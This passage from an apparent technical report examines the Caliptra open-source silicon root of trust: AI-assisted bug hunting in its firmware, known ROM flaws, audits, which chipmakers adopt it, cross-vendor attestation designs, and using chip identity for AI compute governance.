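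The 37 findings also include repeats, because the team did not remove duplicates between runs. Using approximate matching, the team counted 16 separate issues among the 24 findings from Gemini 3.8 Flash. But the maintainers judged only 12 of the roughly 68 reports from Gemini 4 Argon, so the rest may include more real bugs.

Lundin's listed affiliation is Caliptra, and four of the study's five authors did the work while at Google, which helps steer the project. The authors had an interest in showing that their tool works. But the maintainers had less reason to exaggerate the number of bugs in their own code, so the count is more believable than a similar claim from a company selling a scanner.

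#### How much the agents missed

To find out what MJOLNIR misses, the team gave it an older release of Caliptra's core firmware with 34 known security bugs. The project had fixed all of them after both Gemini models' training cutoffs, so the models were unlikely to have been trained on the answers.

| Type of bug | Known bugs | Found with Gemini 3.8 Flash | Found with Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|
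| Published advisory | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Fixed without an advisory | 22 | 6 | 12 |
| Extra hardening | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 34 | 10 | 17 |

The best simple agent found seven with the first model and 12 with the second. Gemini 3.8 Flash initially found 18 of the bugs, but the sceptical review wrongly dismissed eight of them. Results also varied between runs. In five scans of the runtime firmware with this model, 16 of 25 separate issues appeared in only one scan.

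The better model still missed half of the known bugs, so the absence of findings in the DPE is weak evidence that it has no bugs.

#### Severity, ROM bugs and repairs

Only the five bugs with advisories have published severity ratings: one high, three medium and one low. MacDonald and colleagues withhold details of the new findings while the projects work on fixes, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the findings are or how many have been fixed.

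At least ten of the 34 known bugs affect Caliptra's ROM. One allowed somebody to program the UDS while a debug request was active. Another left the permanent identity keys in the key vault unprotected against overwriting.

Two other flaws weaken the advantage of subsystem mode. The first was in the runtime firmware, so makers can patch it. When Caliptra calculated a component's hash itself, one command checked that hash but then recorded the value the component had supplied. The second was in the ROM, which left the operating mode out of its measurements, so a verifier could not tell from them whether Caliptra was in passive or subsystem mode.

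Rust does little to prevent bugs like these. Fifteen of the 34 involve missing permission checks, faulty authentication or signature checks, or a gap between checking something and using it, all of which can occur without a memory error.

### Caspia's claim about the hardware

Caspia Technologies (2026), a security company, claimed in a May press release that its CODAx analyser had found 10 critical and more than 50 high-priority items in Caliptra's hardware code, which MJOLNIR did not scan. The design has over 700 files and 300,000 lines of code.

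Caspia gave details of only one type of problem, in *state machines*, which are circuits that move through a fixed set of stages. If the codes for "locked" and "unlocked" differ in one bit, a single fault can turn one into the other. Designers can make this harder by choosing codes that differ in many bits. OpenTitan's firmware does the same for "true" and "false", whose codes differ in eight bits.

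This is a plausible weakness. NCC Group had suggested a stronger encoding for Caliptra's security state in 2023, and the project opened an issue to consider it. But when an analyser flags an encoding as easy to disturb, that doesn't show that anyone can disturb it in a finished chip, where sensors or other circuits may catch the fault.

The announcement advertised the tool that produced the numbers. It did not list the findings, name the version of Caliptra or explain what made an item critical. Caspia said it was sharing its results with "the appropriate contacts in the industry" and helping to develop corrections. Until somebody publishes the findings and the maintainers' assessment of them, the figures are a reason to review the hardware code but can't be treated as a count of its vulnerabilities.

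### Audits and certificates

NCC Group carried out its audit under S.A.F.E., the Open Compute Project's scheme for independent security reviews. According to CHIPS Alliance's 2025 slides, reviewers have since covered Caliptra's hardware code as well as its ROM and firmware. NCC Group explains that S.A.F.E. has no pass or fail result and only provides assurance that a review was done using a common method.

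IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) describes one level of the scheme, "Scope 3", which covers physical attacks and ideally combines a review of the hardware code with side-channel measurements and fault injection. The client receives a confidential full report, and a shorter signed report is intended for publication. For the operator, a Scope 3 review of A's finished accelerator would be far more useful than another review of the shared firmware, because it would test A's own sensors, layout and fuses.

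A maker must also complete a trademark audit before claiming that a product uses Caliptra, according to Keysight's *Caliptra™️ Audits for OCP S.A.F.E. and CRA Readiness*. Keysight, which offers such audits, adds that many makers combine the audit with a S.A.F.E. review.

The US government's CAVP programme tests whether cryptographic algorithms give correct results, and its CMVP programme validates complete cryptographic modules against FIPS 140-3. CHIPS Alliance describes Caliptra as "NIST CAVP ready and CMVP capable", which is a claim of readiness, not a certificate. Several of the 34 known bugs concern this kind of compliance. In one, the ROM used output from its random-number generator before running the generator's self-test.

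### Does openness make Caliptra safer?

The 2023 audit is the best evidence that openness makes Caliptra more secure. NCC Group found a way to bypass secure boot in the ROM, and the project corrected the flaw before releasing version 1.0 in March 2024. MJOLNIR now checks proposed changes in three root-of-trust projects and scanned more than 800 in four months, so it may catch other bugs while they are still easy to correct.

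Attackers can read the same code. The simple agents in the MJOLNIR study cost less than five dollars per scan of Caliptra's runtime firmware, and most of the reports that experts checked were real bugs. The public record of corrections, which MacDonald and colleagues used to compile their list of 34 bugs, also helps attackers. Operators can install firmware corrections, but older chips will always have the ROM flaws described in the record.

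Keeping a design secret does not solve this problem. MacDonald and colleagues cite boot ROM flaws in Apple devices and the Nintendo Switch. Outsiders found these flaws in closed designs after the products had gone on sale, and the makers could not patch those ROMs either. An open design at least lets outsiders look for such flaws before manufacture, but a maker benefits only if they find them in time. The project released the 2.1 hardware code in October 2025 and published the secure-boot flaw in ROM 2.1.0 and 2.1.1 in August 2026. A maker that sent its design to the factory between those dates could have built the flaw into every chip.

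Such a maker may still have some protection if its own circuits keep the MCU from accessing the memory the attack needs. Attestation cannot confirm this, so the operator has to ask the maker which ROM version is in the accelerator and how the chip protects that memory.

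## Which chips contain Caliptra?

The clearest examples are server-management chips from ASPEED and Axiado. Google describes Caliptra as part of its infrastructure but does not name a chip. No chipmaker appears to have named an AI accelerator that contains Caliptra.

### What "adopted" can mean

Companies and reporters use "adopted" for at least four different things.

| Grade | What the company has done | What the operator gains |
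|---|---|---|
| Steering | Helps to run or develop the project | No information about any chip |
| Intention | Says that it uses or will use Caliptra, without naming a product | A reason to ask which products |
| Named product | Says that a particular chip contains Caliptra | A chip to order, and a version to ask about |
| Checkable identity | Publishes what outsiders need to check that chip's certificates | A way to test the claim |

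For the operator to check the accelerator's identity, maker A would have to publish its root certificate and the reference values for its firmware, and the accelerator would have to supply its IDevID certificate on request. The operator could then buy one accelerator and run the whole check. A valid certificate still wouldn't prove that maker A had used the Caliptra design without modifying it, so the operator would also want the results of a trademark audit.

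### The four founding companies

#### Google

Google has made the strongest statement of the four. Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google* (2024) lists Caliptra as a component of Titanium, the security hardware in Google's servers. It describes Caliptra as an open-source project that Google both contributes to and uses, and gives its purpose as building trust in the firmware on chips "such as CPUs, GPUs, and TPUs". Caliptra works inside each chip package, while Google's older Titan security chip remains on the motherboard, between the boot flash and the main boot devices.

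Google doesn't give a chip model or a Caliptra version. It says that either Titan or Caliptra protects its offload processors, which encrypt stored data and network traffic, but doesn't say which processors have which. Caution is also needed because Google last updated the text in September 2024, only six months after the 1.0 specification. That is very little time to build and install a chip, so Google had either started from an earlier draft or was describing hardware it was still introducing.

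Google's Ironwood TPU has an on-chip root of trust, according to TechBriefly's *Google details Ironwood TPU for large scale inference* (2025). It could be Caliptra or a different design, so Ironwood does not count as a product named as containing Caliptra.

#### Microsoft

At the Hot Chips conference, Microsoft (2025) showed Caliptra in a diagram of its secure system architecture, which suggests that it at least intends to use Caliptra. Elsewhere Microsoft presents Caliptra as a contribution to the open-source community. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes that version as a subsystem "designed for seamless integration into secure devices". None of these sources identifies a Microsoft processor or accelerator that contains Caliptra.

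The Hot Chips diagram also includes the Azure Integrated HSM, a chip that protects encryption keys within a server. TechRadar's *Who says crime doesn't pay* reports that Microsoft has put its own security chip in all Azure servers. That chip is the HSM, so its deployment is not evidence that those servers contain Caliptra.

#### AMD

AMD does not appear to have named a processor or GPU that contains Caliptra. In the Open Compute Project's 2022 announcement, AMD's Mark Papermaster promised that the company would remain "an active participant in Caliptra". SemiAnalysis reported at the time that Google and Microsoft wanted Caliptra in their silicon in 2024, with AMD aiming for soon afterwards. AMD's engineers are still involved, and the programme for CHIPS Alliance's October 2026 summit lists one of them as presenting, with a Google engineer, a way for operators to install their own identity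 certificates on devices.

#### Nvidia

Nvidia's Paul Chou said in the same 2022 announcement that the company was working with Caliptra on "secure, scalable and standardized security protocols across confidential devices". He didn't name a product, and Nvidia doesn't appear to have named one since. A team at Nvidia found the most serious of the 2026 firmware flaws, so its engineers know the version 2 code well. They may be preparing to use it, or may have been reviewing it for the project, which Nvidia helps run.

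Nvidia already has its own identity scheme and documents a public web service that supplies the certificates needed to attest its devices. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA launches BlueField-4 DPU* describes a chip for network and storage traffic that has a hardware root of trust and supports attestation over SPDM. Neither feature requires Caliptra. A checkable Caliptra identity would need a similar certificate service, but Nvidia's customers can use the existing one to check devices without waiting for Caliptra.

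### ASPEED and Axiado

ASPEED makes *baseboard management controllers* (BMCs), the small computers through which an operator controls a server remotely, and calls itself the world's largest supplier of them. In June 2026, ASPEED (2026) announced that four of its chips had "fully adopted" the Caliptra 2.x architecture:

- **AST2700**, a BMC.
- **AST1040**, a smaller controller that takes over some of the main management chip's work.
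- **AST1840**, a similar controller with programmable logic, which also supports Caliptra's streaming boot.
- **AST1080**, a separate root-of-trust chip that protects a server's firmware before startup.

The Caliptra version number given for the AST2700 is puzzling. ASPEED (2024) said that customers had received samples in early 2024, when Caliptra 1.0 was barely finished and 2.0 was more than a year away, so those samples cannot have contained the released 2.0 design. ASPEED may have changed the chip before mass production, or it may be using "2.x" loosely. Startup code published by QEMU, a project that emulates hardware in software, supports AST2700 platforms labelled A1 and A2 and can load their software from a Caliptra manifest. This is evidence for ASPEED's claim that the chip uses Caliptra, but not for the version number. An operator should ask which Caliptra hardware and ROM are in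 the revision it is buying.

PUFsecurity (2026), which sells security components to chip designers, said in October that its PUFrt product is in Caliptra products from ASPEED. ASPEED's June announcement confirms that it has Caliptra products but doesn't mention PUFsecurity, so the claim about PUFrt rests on PUFsecurity's statement alone.

Axiado offers Caliptra 1.0 as an option in its Trusted Control/Compute Unit (TCU), another server-management chip, so some TCUs may not have it. According to Axiado, Caliptra measures the firmware of Secure Vault, the TCU's other security component, before that firmware runs.

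ASPEED's and Axiado's chips sit beside the accelerators in a server. The seller of a server with an AST2700 and eight of A's accelerators could truthfully advertise Caliptra even if all eight accelerators used A's private design. The operator would learn nothing about the accelerators' firmware from a valid certificate issued by the management controller.

ASPEED's announcement also gives no source for root certificates or reference values. No outsider is known to have checked the Caliptra certificates of any of these products.

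### Drives, network chips and unnamed products

A drive that implements OCP L.O.C.K., the key-management scheme for encrypted drives, needs Caliptra because the scheme is an extension of it. SNIA's *OCP Storage Project Update* (2025) listed version 1.0 of the scheme as "coming soon". Samsung engineers were due to describe "ongoing compliance efforts" at the 2026 summit, which suggests that they are working on more than a specification, but neither source names a drive.

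Marvell, which makes network and storage chips, is also involved. One of its engineers was due to present a method for using Caliptra as the only source of encryption keys for a chip's other hardware blocks. CHIPS Alliance's wider list of participants includes Nuvoton and ScaleFlux. For the operator, this is at most evidence that these companies help steer the project, because a company can contribute to an open-source project for years without shipping it.

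PUFsecurity says that its PUFrt component is also in security systems from several large memory manufacturers and in "networking-related chips". It does not name the companies or make clear whether those systems contain Caliptra or only PUFrt.

MacDonald and colleagues write that open-source roots of trust, including Caliptra, "now ship in production". One co-author is from the Caliptra project and is well placed to know. They name Chromebooks as the product that uses OpenTitan, but they name no product for Caliptra. There are therefore probably chips with Caliptra in use that outsiders cannot identify.

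| Company | Product named | Caliptra version | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | None | Not stated | Intention, with a claim of present use |
| Microsoft | None | Not stated | Intention |
| AMD | None | Not stated | Steering, with a reported intention |
| Nvidia | None | Not stated | Steering |
| ASPEED | AST2700, AST1040, AST1840, AST1080 | "2.x" | Named product |
| Axiado | TCU, as an option | 1.0 | Named product |
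| Samsung, Kioxia, Solidigm | None | Not stated | Steering, through L.O.C.K. |

### What chipmakers buy around the core

Caliptra's code is free, but a chipmaker still has to supply the fuses, the source of randomness and the defences against physical attack. Several companies sell these parts.

Rambus sells the CryptoManager Root of Trust, a block that sits next to an unmodified Caliptra core. According to EE World, it adds a second secure processor, protected memory, storage for keys and data, and circuits that speed up cryptography. It also handles communication between Caliptra, the host processor and the rest of the chip. Rambus supplies the drivers, security applications, and defences against side-channel and fault-injection attacks.

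Chipmakers pay for this because an open specification alone "doesn't get a chip through certification or into production", according to EE World. A company building its first accelerator may have nobody who has designed a glitch sensor or taken a product through FIPS 140-3. Rambus also supports regional cryptographic algorithms, which helps makers selling the same chip in several countries. The Caliptra core stays unmodified, so the maker can add all this without creating a private version of the shared design.

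PUFsecurity's PUFrt generates a secret unique to each chip, provides one-time-programmable memory and supplies random numbers for both Caliptra 1.x and 2.x. PUFrt completed a S.A.F.E. Scope 3 review in 2026, which PUFsecurity calls an approval, although the scheme has no pass mark. The review covered PUFrt but not ASPEED's finished chips, and a chipmaker could still connect a well-designed component incorrectly.

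These purchases mean an operator has to trust more companies. If A and B buy the same component for generating secrets, a flaw in it could expose both makers' accelerators, even though the flaw isn't in Caliptra. If they buy from different suppliers, the same Caliptra version may resist physical attack well in one accelerator and poorly in the other.

### Do Microsoft and Google require it?

SemiAnalysis wrote in 2022 that it "seems clear" that the two companies would require Caliptra in all the compute, networking, memory and storage-controller chips they bought. That requirement would give suppliers a strong commercial reason to adopt Caliptra. The report was based on conversations with a few engineers at the launch, and neither company appears to have published the requirement.

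In the Caliptra specification, CHIPS Alliance gives the objective as defining capabilities that "must be implemented" in the chip of any device in a cloud platform. This states the project's aim, but it doesn't commit Microsoft or Google to reject chips without those capabilities.

The Open Compute Project has published a set of minimum requirements called S.O.L.I.D. (Securing Of Latest Infrastructure Devices). Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* dates version 1.0 to January 2026. Tetrel's *Open Compute Project*, a page from a firm that carries out S.A.F.E. reviews, describes S.O.L.I.D. as the minimum that cloud providers expect of every component supporting their production systems, including the supplier's business processes. Suppliers declare their own compliance, and reviewers can check those declarations during a S.A.F.E. assessment.

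Tetrel does not mention Caliptra as part of that minimum. It describes Caliptra audits separately, as a service for vendors "who want to integrate Caliptra into their products", which suggests that integrating it is optional. A cloud company could still require Caliptra in a private contract. Such terms normally stay private, so the lack of a public requirement is only weak evidence that no requirement exists.

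A strict rule would also be hard to apply to accelerators. Microsoft can tell a drive supplier that it will buy from a competitor instead, but it has less choice when its customers want a particular GPU.

### Accelerator makers with no known commitment

Amazon, Meta, Broadcom and Huawei make or design AI accelerators, but none of them is on the steering committee, on CHIPS Alliance's list of community members or among the speakers for the Caliptra-related sessions at the 2026 summit. Intel had a speaker on one summit panel, about running AI across many sites, but that does not commit Intel to putting Caliptra in its chips.

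These companies may still use Caliptra without announcing it, since the licence lets anyone do so. They may also have their own roots of trust. Shah reported at Caliptra's launch that Intel and AMD were adding proprietary protections to their processors. If the operator's maker B were one of these companies, it might offer good attestation without using Caliptra.

### From a specification to a working server

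Part of the gap between the 2022 announcements and today's short list of products is ordinary development time. The first draft of the specification came out in October 2022, and version 1.0 followed 17 months later. A chipmaker then has to fit the block into its design, test the combination, manufacture samples, correct mistakes and start volume production. Server makers also need time to test the chips.

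ASPEED delivered samples of the AST2700 in early 2024 and expected mass production in 2025. ServeTheHome was surprised to see the chip at a trade show in mid-2025 because it felt more like a device for 2026 or later.

A maker also has to decide which version of Caliptra to build in, because it can't replace the hardware or ROM afterwards. Version 1.0 was ready first but lacks subsystem mode and quantum-resistant identities. Version 2.1 adds support for L.O.C.K., but waiting for it delays the product. A maker that adopted 2.1 as soon as it appeared may have had to choose again in 2026 between keeping to its schedule and waiting for the corrected ROM.

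An accelerator whose designers chose version 2.1 on its release in October 2025 could easily still be in development, so the absence of named accelerators with 2.1 is weak evidence about whether makers want it. Development time is a weaker explanation in the case of version 1.0, which has been available since March 2024. Google and Microsoft had hoped to have Caliptra in their own silicon that year. Either they have built such chips and not identified them, or their plans have slipped.

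## Could accelerators from all makers share one identity scheme?

Accelerators from different makers could share nearly all the technical parts of an identity scheme, and one program could check every maker's chips. The standards don't settle who vouches for each chip or who can withdraw that approval, and nobody keeps a common list of chips.

### The scheme, part by part

The operator has accelerators from makers A and B and wants to check both the same way. The table splits the scheme into nine parts.

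| Part | DICE | Caliptra | Other standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key derivation | Fixes the principle, permits different formulas | Fixes it | None needed |
| Certificate format | Fixes the extensions, makes their fields optional | Fixes the fields | X.509 |
| Device identifier | Optional | A 128-bit number that the maker chooses | Optional in the Open Compute Project's evidence format |
| Evidence format | Permits several | Offers two | The Open Compute Project's format has four compulsory items |
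| Transport | Leaves it open | Signs for a responder elsewhere on the chip | SPDM fixes the messages |
| Root certificates | Leaves them to the maker | Leaves them to the maker, and optionally the owner | No common root |
| Reference values | Permits several kinds of manifest | Leaves them to the maker | CoRIM, a draft that makers can extend |
| Revocation | Fixes what a list entry can contain | Recommends a service for the IDevID only | X.509 lists |
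| List of issued chips | None | None | None |

Differences between makers' certificates are a bigger problem for a shared scheme than differences in key derivation, which hardly matter because no outsider calculates a CDI. Two makers can follow the DICE rules and still report the same fact differently. For example, the Trusted Computing Group allows a maker to report debug mode with a flag in TcbInfo, in the private vendorInfo field or in another evidence format. The maker can also load different firmware in debug mode, so that the hash changes, or have the lower layer withhold the CDI. A verifier written for one maker's method may therefore fail to find the debug status in another maker's certificate.

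The identifiers could also clash, because makers A and B each choose their own serial numbers for Caliptra and nothing prevents them from choosing the same one. A common list would need to record the maker with the number, or use the hash of the IDevID public key, which every Caliptra certificate for that key already contains. The hash would work less well for other DICE chips whose permanent key changes when the maker patches Layer 0.

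The Open Compute Project's *OCP Profile for IETF Entity Attestation Token* defines one signed message format for evidence from processors, drives and accelerators. Each message must contain the verifier's nonce, the debug status, the measurements and a number that identifies the format. This is stricter than TcbInfo, in which even the debug flag is optional. The signing key doesn't have to come from DICE, so B could use the format with a root of trust of its own design. So far the format supports only ECDSA signatures, and the project plans a separate version for ML-DSA.

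Chips don't have to use this format. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Common Commands* makes the command that returns attestation evidence optional, and allows it to return either the Open Compute Project's message or a signed PCR quote. OpenPRoT, the open-source firmware project, also allows two formats. A verifier for mixed hardware therefore has to read more than one format.

Makers are closer to agreement on transport. Nvidia stores the certificate chain for its network devices in SPDM slot 0 (Nvidia, 2026), and Caliptra reserves the same slot for the maker's chain.

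Nvidia also shares reference values for those devices in CoRIM, a manifest format that Birkholz, Fossati and colleagues are still drafting in *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest* (2026). But vendors can add private extensions to the common format. *Intel Profile for Remote Attestation* (Beaney, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) adds measurement types that only Intel uses, and rules for accepting any value within a range. A verifier that supports only plain CoRIM would have to be updated to handle Intel's additions.

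### The same check on two accelerators

Suppose both makers use Caliptra. A's accelerator has version 2.1 in subsystem mode, and B's has version 1.2 in passive mode.

1. The verifier sends each accelerator a nonce over SPDM and asks for slot 0.
2. Each returns a chain with the same links, from the provisioning CA through the IDevID, LDevID and alias keys to a DPE leaf key. The same code can read both, but it needs A's root certificate for one and B's for the other.
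3. The verifier checks the hashes of Caliptra's firmware. If both makers had built the same release in the same way, these hashes could even match. With versions 1.2 and 2.1 they don't.
4. It calculates the expected hash of the security settings for each accelerator.
5. It checks the measurements of the other components. The makers choose the labels for these, so the verifier needs each maker's manifest to find out which entry is the memory controller.
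6. It checks the signatures over the nonces.

The operator needs one program and two sets of data. Both accelerators may pass, but A's result is stronger evidence because in passive mode B's hashes come from B's own boot code. The operator might therefore send confidential work only to A's accelerators. B's accelerators would also fail any policy that required a quantum-resistant identity.

If B uses a proprietary root of trust but adopts the Open Compute Project's evidence format, the program can still read the debug status, compare the firmware hashes and check the signature. But it can't determine from the message alone whether B's signing key changes when the attesting firmware changes. The operator also needs B's documentation, because if the key stays the same, malware that takes over that firmware and survives a restart could keep signing approved hashes.

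If B has its own format too, the operator has to run B's checking code or send the evidence to B's service and accept the result. This is workable with two makers, but five makers and 20 organisations that run verifiers would need up to 100 integrations. A common format would need five implementations in chips and 20 in verifiers.

### Who signs for the chips?

The nine parts leave the choice of root certificates open. The operator could trust a list of makers, sign certificates for its own chips, or rely on one authority for the whole industry.

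| | Separate roots and a shared list | Owner's certificates | Joint root authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can issue false identities | Any listed maker, or a thief with its signing key | The owner at any time, a maker at enrolment | The authority and any maker it has authorised |
| Who can revoke | The maker for one chip, the list's keeper for a whole maker | The owner, for verifiers that trust its root | The authority for a maker, whoever signed for a chip |
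| What happens on resale | The maker's certificate stays valid | The buyer enrols the chip again | The certificate stays valid |

#### A shared list of makers' roots

Each maker could keep its own root, and somebody could publish a list of the roots that verifiers should trust. This option needs the least new infrastructure. Web browsers already use a similar list of the certificate authorities they accept. The CHIPS Alliance could publish one for makers that have passed its trademark audit, but no such list for accelerators appears to exist.

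The list of accepted roots should tie each root to one maker's name. Otherwise, maker B could sign a certificate that identifies a chip as maker A's, and a verifier that trusts any listed root would accept it. Even with this rule, maker A could sign certificates under its own name for any number of chips that don't exist. Removing a dishonest maker from the list would also disqualify every genuine chip it had sold.

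When the operator sells an accelerator, the buyer can still check it against A's root. The certificate doesn't include the owner's name, so it doesn't have to change after the sale and contains no record of it.

#### Certificates from the owner

Engineers from AMD, Nvidia, Google and Broadcom are drafting rules at the Open Compute Project for owners who want to certify chips themselves. The main benefit for a fleet with accelerators from several makers is that verifiers need only the operator's root certificate.

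1. The operator's enrolment server sends a nonce and says which of the accelerator's keys it wants to certify.
2. The accelerator returns the public key and a list of what that key depends on, such as field entropy or the first firmware. It signs all of this with an attestation key.
3. The server follows the signature to A's root and makes any other checks the operator requires.
4. The server signs a certificate and installs it in a free SPDM slot. An example from the CHIPS Alliance uses slot 2.
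5. From then on, verifiers ask for that slot.

SPDM's ordinary signing request is signed only by the key being certified, so it doesn't show which device sent it. The outer signature in step 2 fixes this. It also makes it possible to certify an LDevID, for which Caliptra has no signing request. In that case, the request has zeros in place of the LDevID's own signature, and the outer signature authenticates the request. Someone who has stolen the UDS could produce the outer signature too, so the precautions for onboarding still apply.

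With this design, the operator relies on A's certificate authority only at enrolment. If someone later steals A's signing key, the operator's verifiers will reject the thief's new certificates because they don't chain to the operator's root.

An accelerator can hold certificates from several parties at once. A cloud customer who leases the accelerator could certify a key that depends on the owner's settings and the first firmware. If the operator changed either, the key would change and the customer's certificate would stop working. The certificate would work again if the operator reversed the change, so this mechanism can't replace revocation. The draft leaves revocation out of scope, and its sections on installing certificates and on confidential computing are still marked "TODO".

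On resale, the seller should revoke its certificate and the buyer should issue a new one, starting from A's chain. If the seller certified the LDevID and a field entropy slot is still free, the buyer can make the old certificate useless by filling that slot. If both slots are full, the key stays the same, and only the seller's revocation prevents the seller's verifiers from accepting the chip. The Open Compute Project has a separate proposal for transferring device ownership, with an example that uses Caliptra.

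This design suits an operator checking its own machines, but it gives little assurance to anyone who distrusts the operator, because the operator could sign certificates for accelerators that don't exist.

#### A joint root authority

One authority could sign for all makers, so verifiers would need only one root. Neither the Trusted Computing Group, the Open Compute Project nor the CHIPS Alliance appears to have proposed this for accelerators.

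The authority could certify each maker's provisioning CA and leave the rest to the makers. This would be much like the shared list, except that a verifier's operator who disagreed with the authority about one maker would need a way to override the authority's decision.

The authority could instead sign every chip's certificate itself. Digital Content Protection (2025) argues that installing device certificates at an outside factory adds no exposure, because the certificates contain no manufacturing secrets. The authority could therefore sign them in one secure place and send them to the packaging plants. It would still have to verify that each certificate request came from a real chip, a problem that Caliptra 1.0 left unsolved.

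An authority that signed every certificate would have a complete list of the identities it had issued, which neither of the other designs produces automatically. Makers with separate roots could create a similar list by publishing each certificate in a public log, as website certificate authorities do. They might refuse, because the log would show competitors how many chips they made.

A joint authority would also be an unusually valuable target. Anyone who stole its key could forge identities for accelerators from every maker. A government with power over the authority could order it to drop a foreign maker, and makers who expected this would have good reason not to join. It seems better for the operator to check each chip against its maker's root on arrival and use the operator's own root afterwards.

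### One verifier for unlike chips

Whichever root the operator trusts, its verifier has to handle the different formats used by accelerators already on the market. In current work, the server, the verifier, or a program that comes with the evidence translates these formats.

Poirier and colleagues propose translating the device evidence on the server. In their draft, software inside a customer's protected virtual machine sends the verifier's nonce to the processor and to every device assigned to the machine, then repackages their answers in one signed message. Each device has its own section, named from the device's certificate (for example, "spdm:ACME:WIDGET:0123456789"). The section can contain SPDM measurements, certificates or both, and a report on whether the device has locked its configuration against changes by the host.

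A's and B's accelerators could therefore appear together in a format that one program can read. But a device may supply measurements without certificates, which would leave its identity unproven. Older devices that can't attest may appear with just a vendor code and a device code, which an impostor can copy. The verifier's policy therefore has to be stricter than the format.

The draft also leaves the matching of devices to reference values for a later document. The attestation group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardizes internet protocols, has adopted the draft from Poirier and colleagues. In September 2026, the group replaced it with its own version.

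Another draft, from the IETF (2025), describes how a verifier can convert DICE's TcbInfo, SPDM measurements and a third format into one internal form without losing their meaning. OpenPRoT plans a verifier on the server itself, with plug-ins for evidence that isn't in the Open Compute Project's format.

Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMee*, object to such plug-ins. Each one adds code that reads data from a possible attacker, and existing verifiers run that code without isolating it. A bug in the plug-in for an obscure chip could compromise the checks on every other chip. This gives operators a reason to support few platforms, and makers of new chips end up writing their own verifiers. The number of plug-ins also grows faster than the number of makers. Trustee, an open-source verifier, for example, treats AMD's and Intel's protected virtual machines as four platforms, because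 Microsoft's Azure cloud wraps the evidence from each in another layer.

In TrustMee, the evidence arrives with a small checking program, or a reference to one.

1. The verifier hashes the program and runs it in a *sandbox*, which cuts it off from the rest of the verifier.
2. The program reads the evidence, checks the signatures and certificates, and returns the claims in a standard form.
3. The verifier compares the claims with reference values and signs the result. The result includes the program's hash and, where available, its signer's public key.

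An attacker could supply a program that approves everything, but its hash and signer wouldn't be on the list of programs the operator accepts. The operator still has to trust B's program to verify B's chips correctly. A mistake in that program shouldn't affect the result for A's chips, as long as the sandbox isolates it.

Sadri Sinaki and colleagues built checking programs for AMD's and Intel's protected environments and for two software schemes. After warming up, their system took about as long as Trustee on Intel's evidence and added less than 3 milliseconds on AMD's. None of the programs was for an accelerator. The design should carry over to accelerators because the verifier itself contains nothing specific to a processor, but someone would have to write and sign a program for each accelerator family.

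### What chip governance would gain

An identity that is hard to fake would help regulators who want to know where advanced accelerators are and what people do with them. Governance proposals seldom specify one, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey, reports that a proposal for a *FlexHEG* (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) recommends Caliptra or OpenTitan for the processor that would monitor an AI chip from inside a tamper-proof enclosure.

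An identity check proves only that something has used a key. Finding out where the chip is, who owns it or what it is being used for requires other mechanisms, as does learning anything about a chip that nobody queries.

#### Owner

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes a register in which owners record their chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator, and update the record at each sale. It rates the register as highly feasible, with less than a year of work needed. The register could start with serial numbers, but certified keys would make it harder to register fictitious chips or to pass off replicas as real ones, as in the Manhattan smuggling case.

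Inspectors wouldn't have to test every chip. Suppose an owner has registered 10,000 accelerators and secretly sold 500. If inspectors choose 60 of the registered chips at random, the chance of picking at least one missing chip is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. They would have to connect directly to each machine, because the owner could forward an identity check sent over a network to a chip that had been sold.

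#### Location

Timing can help with that last problem. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* describes delay-based checks as the most promising. A trusted server sends the chip a nonce and measures how long the signed reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server, or 1,500 km if signals travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum. Forwarding the nonce to a chip farther away only adds delay. Each millisecond of signing time that the regulator can't account for loosens the estimate by about 100 km.

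This check needs the chip's identity key, because otherwise any computer near the server could answer. The key is also the weak point, because an owner who extracts it can put it in an ordinary computer at the approved site and ship the accelerator abroad.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) argues that location reports could support export controls and, later, international agreements. The proposed Chip Security Act in the US Congress would require advanced American chips to be able to report their location. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the required features could compromise the systems that contain them. ITI, an industry group that represents companies selling American chips, objects on commercial grounds. It argues in DQIndia's *The Unintended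 Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that a government mandate would push foreign buyers towards other countries' chips.

The Center for AI Safety replies that location software could be transparent, under the chip owner's control, and use the same secure channels as Nvidia's attestation services. It could not disable or slow the chip. This is a fair answer to the fear of a backdoor, but an owner who controls the software can also switch it off. Regulators would need a rule that treats a chip's failure to report its location as a violation, and a way to allow for chips that are broken or in storage.

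Huizenga (2026), one of the bill's sponsors, also proposed an amendment in June that would begin with a government assessment. The assessment would look for mechanisms that reliably show whether someone has diverted a chip, and for incentives for the whole industry to include them.

#### Use

Boot measurements show which firmware started but not what the chip is used for, since the same firmware can run a weather model or train a model that designs weapons. According to the 2026 survey, counters in Nvidia's H100 GPUs already record calculations and data traffic. A root of trust could sign the readings, but designers would first have to stop the owner from resetting or bypassing the counters. The survey also cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms have "low technological readiness" and no working prototypes.

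#### The owner as adversary

Caliptra mostly protects owners from outsiders. For a regulator, the attacker may be the owner, who could have the chip for years. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) calls for open, auditable mechanisms that can resist tampering even by states. Caliptra is open and auditable, but its threat model excludes anyone who opens the package. The tamper-proof enclosure in the FlexHEG design would have to protect against those attackers.

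A regulator could not use the owner's certificates for this purpose, though they are convenient for the operator. It would have to rely on the makers' roots or run its own, and either way it would depend on each maker's factory process.

### Should the industry share a format or a chip block?

A shared standard could let reviewers concentrate on one design, operators maintain one verifier, and large buyers put one requirement in their contracts. These benefits require different degrees of sharing. Reviewers get a single design to audit only if makers build the same root-of-trust block into their chips. Operators can use a single verifier as long as all makers produce evidence in a common format, which each maker can do with its own root of trust.

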